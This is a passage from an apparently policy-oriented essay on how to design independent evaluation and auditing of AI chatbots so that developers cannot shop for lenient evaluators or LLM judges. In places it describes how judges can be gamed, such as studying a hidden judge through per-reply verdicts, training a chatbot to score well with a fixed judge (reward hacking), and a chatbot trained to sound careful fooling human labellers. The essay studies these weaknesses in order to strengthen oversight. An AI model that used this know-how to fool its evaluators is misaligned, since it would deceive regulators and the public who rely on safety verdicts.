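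OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but a company could misuse them to reject a harsh evaluator. Publishing how many people it turned down, and the general reason for each, would make such misuse easier to detect.

A company that works with several evaluators can also choose which one gets each question. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. It could send its most awkward questions to an evaluator that is less free to report the answers. There is no evidence that it has done so. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. A fixed public list of questions, each assigned to a named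 evaluator, would remove most of this choice.

### Disclosing how an evaluation was done

Readers can judge these arrangements because the assessors described them. Most older reports gave much less information. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form with six kinds of information:

- who the evaluators are;
- what they evaluated;
- how they did it;
- what access and resources they had;
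- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what they evaluated but 0.35 on access. They averaged 0.15 on selection and payment, which matter most for evaluator shopping; 17 reports gave no information and the other three gave very little. These scores measure only how much the reports disclosed, so a well-run evaluation could score badly.

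The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard goes further and sets minimum conditions for the evaluation itself. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need enough access to the system, computing power for exploratory tests, and time, as well as control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Transluce has promised to use this standard to report its conditions at OpenAI, so readers will be able to see where the pilot fell short.

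An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still shop among LLM judges. Adan and colleagues treat choosing metrics and automated scorers as a form of authority over an evaluation, separate from the right to contribute test questions. In a 2025 exercise run jointly by several governments' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the UK led the main testing and analysis. People who write the questions do not control the verdict if another party chooses the scoring software.

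An audit card should therefore also state who chose the judge, when they fixed its configuration, and how many other configurations anyone ran on the same answers. With those facts, a reader could apply the five-judge calculation to a real report.

### Choosing and paying auditors

A disclosure form still leaves the developer free to pick its auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. They write that developers now usually negotiate a separate contract with each auditor, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. With standard terms, an auditor could not win business by offering a contract that makes its findings easier to suppress.

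Their proposal includes mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A government-backed body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US. The body could find unusually lenient auditors by comparing different auditors' verdicts on similar systems.

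Two other parts of the proposal are relevant to software. Auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria rather than merely confirm results from tests the company selected. Their conclusions should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Expiry would stop a developer from citing an old pass for a chatbot it has since changed, or from continuing to use a judge whose measured error rates no longer apply.

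Many of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might perform such audits, so they have an interest in a rule that creates demand for audits. Their experience also makes them well placed to know how companies restrict auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

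Governments could pay evaluators instead. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Rules for the software

None of these measures settles which evaluator is used. Four rules could: the developer names a primary evaluator in advance, a third party logs every run, a registry publishes every registered result, and someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator. The hardest case for each rule is a developer that first experiments in private.

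If the five evaluators described earlier, with false pass rates of 5% to 60%, make independent errors, a developer that tries all five in private will get at least one pass for 74% of unsafe chatbots. It can then register an evaluator that passed its chatbot as the primary one, run it again on the same answers, and truthfully report that it followed its plan. Registering an evaluator therefore protects the public only if the developer does so before it has any answers to test, or if the official test uses new requests.

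New requests remove most of the gain from luck. Suppose a regulator requires at least 95% of a chatbot's replies to 200 requests to be safe, and uses an accurate judge. A chatbot that replies safely 93% of the time should fail, but sometimes it will be lucky:

| What the developer does | Chance of an official pass |
|---|---|
| Takes the official test once | 17% |
| Tests ten equally safe versions in private and submits one that passed, with the same requests in the official test | 84% |
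| Does the same, but the official test uses new requests | 17% |
| Takes up to three official tests, each with new requests | 42% |

The 84% figure holds only if the ten versions' results are independent, and it would be lower if they tended to fail on the same requests. If the versions differ in quality, private testing also helps the developer find a safer one, and using new requests preserves that benefit.

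A developer can still gain by registering a lenient judge, such as the one in the first example that passes 60% of unsafe chatbots. The regulator needs to either pick the judge itself or set a maximum false pass rate for judges, measured on labelled items that the developer did not choose.

Outsiders cannot log every private run a developer makes, so a third party should run the official judge. The developer would give the third party access to the chatbot. The third party would send the requests, collect the replies, run the judge and issue a signed record that includes the number of attempts. Regulators and customers would accept only verdicts with such a record. The developer could still run hundreds of private tests but could not cite them.

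This arrangement also stops the developer from supplying only the replies it likes. The third party would still have to check that the chatbot it tested is the one the public uses. It would also have to count attempts across closely related versions, or a developer could restart the count by changing one setting after each failure.

Publishing every registered result reveals the three official attempts in the table, including the two failures that may have come first, but not tests the developer never registered. Developers therefore have to register before the third party sends any requests, and if one withdraws after that point, the withdrawal should be published. As in New York, someone also has to look for developers that should have registered and did not. A list of all chatbots above a certain number of users would show which developers are missing.

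Developers can fairly object that publishing a failed test of an unreleased chatbot could expose trade secrets or show criminals what it will do. Until release, the registry could withhold the details and publish only the number and outcome of the attempts. If the developer never releases the chatbot, the public loses little, unless the company uses it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise during internal use, long before release. A registry of finished products would miss these risks, so it cannot replace assessors inside the company.

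Assigning the judge after the developer submits its chatbot prevents the developer from picking the most lenient judge. The assigning body needs a pool of judges that all meet the same accuracy standard. If the pool is public, though, a developer can test its chatbot against every judge and adjust the chatbot until they all pass it.

### If everyone must use the same judge

The strongest argument against assigned judges is that they give developers a fixed target. If a regulator requires one judge for every chatbot, each developer has reason to study that judge and train its chatbot to score well with it. This can go wrong, as it did in the training experiments with reward models, where scores kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. A developer that secretly chose its own judge would at least not have the same target as the whole industry.

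A single judge's errors would also affect every product at once. Suppose ten developers each submit an unsafe chatbot, and any judge has a 20% chance of passing it. If a different, independent judge evaluates each chatbot, two pass on average, and all ten pass only about once in ten million cases. If all ten chatbots share a fault and the one official judge has a 20% chance of missing it, two still pass on average, but all ten pass a fifth of the time. Society may cope much better with two unsafe chatbots than with ten that fail in the same way.

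Free choice carries the same danger, because developers that want a pass will tend to choose the same lenient judge and share its errors. A regulator will find those errors harder to correct than if it could replace one official judge. But the objection shows that a mandated judge needs protection against both gaming and shared mistakes.

**Rotation** is the simplest protection. The regulator replaces the judge at intervals, or draws one from a pool for each test, so a developer that has tuned its chatbot to one judge may face another. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli's nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones would, so a trick that works on one judge may well work on the next. Among judges that are accurate enough, a regulator should choose partly by how rarely they repeat the old judge's errors on labelled items.

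Rotation also makes it hard to compare scores from different years, unless the regulator runs the old and new judges on the same replies at each change and publishes both results.

A **hidden judge**, whose model and prompt the regulator keeps secret, is harder to study, but a developer can still learn something about it from each result the regulator releases. Suppose a developer suspects that the judge is lenient towards replies that begin with an apology. It could start half of its chatbot's replies that way. If the regulator returns a verdict on each of the 200 replies, the developer can compare the two halves and find out from a single test. It would learn almost nothing from one overall pass or fail. The regulator should therefore return as little detail as it can and limit the number of attempts.

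Secrecy prevents honest developers from checking a verdict they believe is wrong or learning what to fix. The regulator could describe failures in general terms, let developers appeal to human reviewers, and publish each judge's full configuration and verdicts after retiring it. Outside researchers could then look for errors, but only after the judge had affected some products. The regulator's staff would know the secret configurations, so they would need rules against going straight to work for a developer.

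**Human-labelled checks** are the best protection because they work even when the judge is easy to fool. After each test, the regulator has people label a random sample of the replies, including those the judge passed. Suppose the judge passes 96% of 1,000 replies and 96% of a random 200 of them, but people pass only 88% of those 200. The margin of error on the human figure is about 4.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Prediction-powered inference would put the official score at 88%, and the developer would gain nothing on average by training its chatbot to score well with the judge.

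A regulator can afford to label 200 replies for each chatbot, especially if it tests only widely used products. The labellers should work for the regulator, not know which developer's chatbot they are reading, and have enough expertise to recognise dangerous instructions. A chatbot trained to sound careful may persuade a tired labeller as easily as it persuades an AI judge, so for subjects such as weapons or medicine the regulator should pay specialists to check whether the instructions would work.
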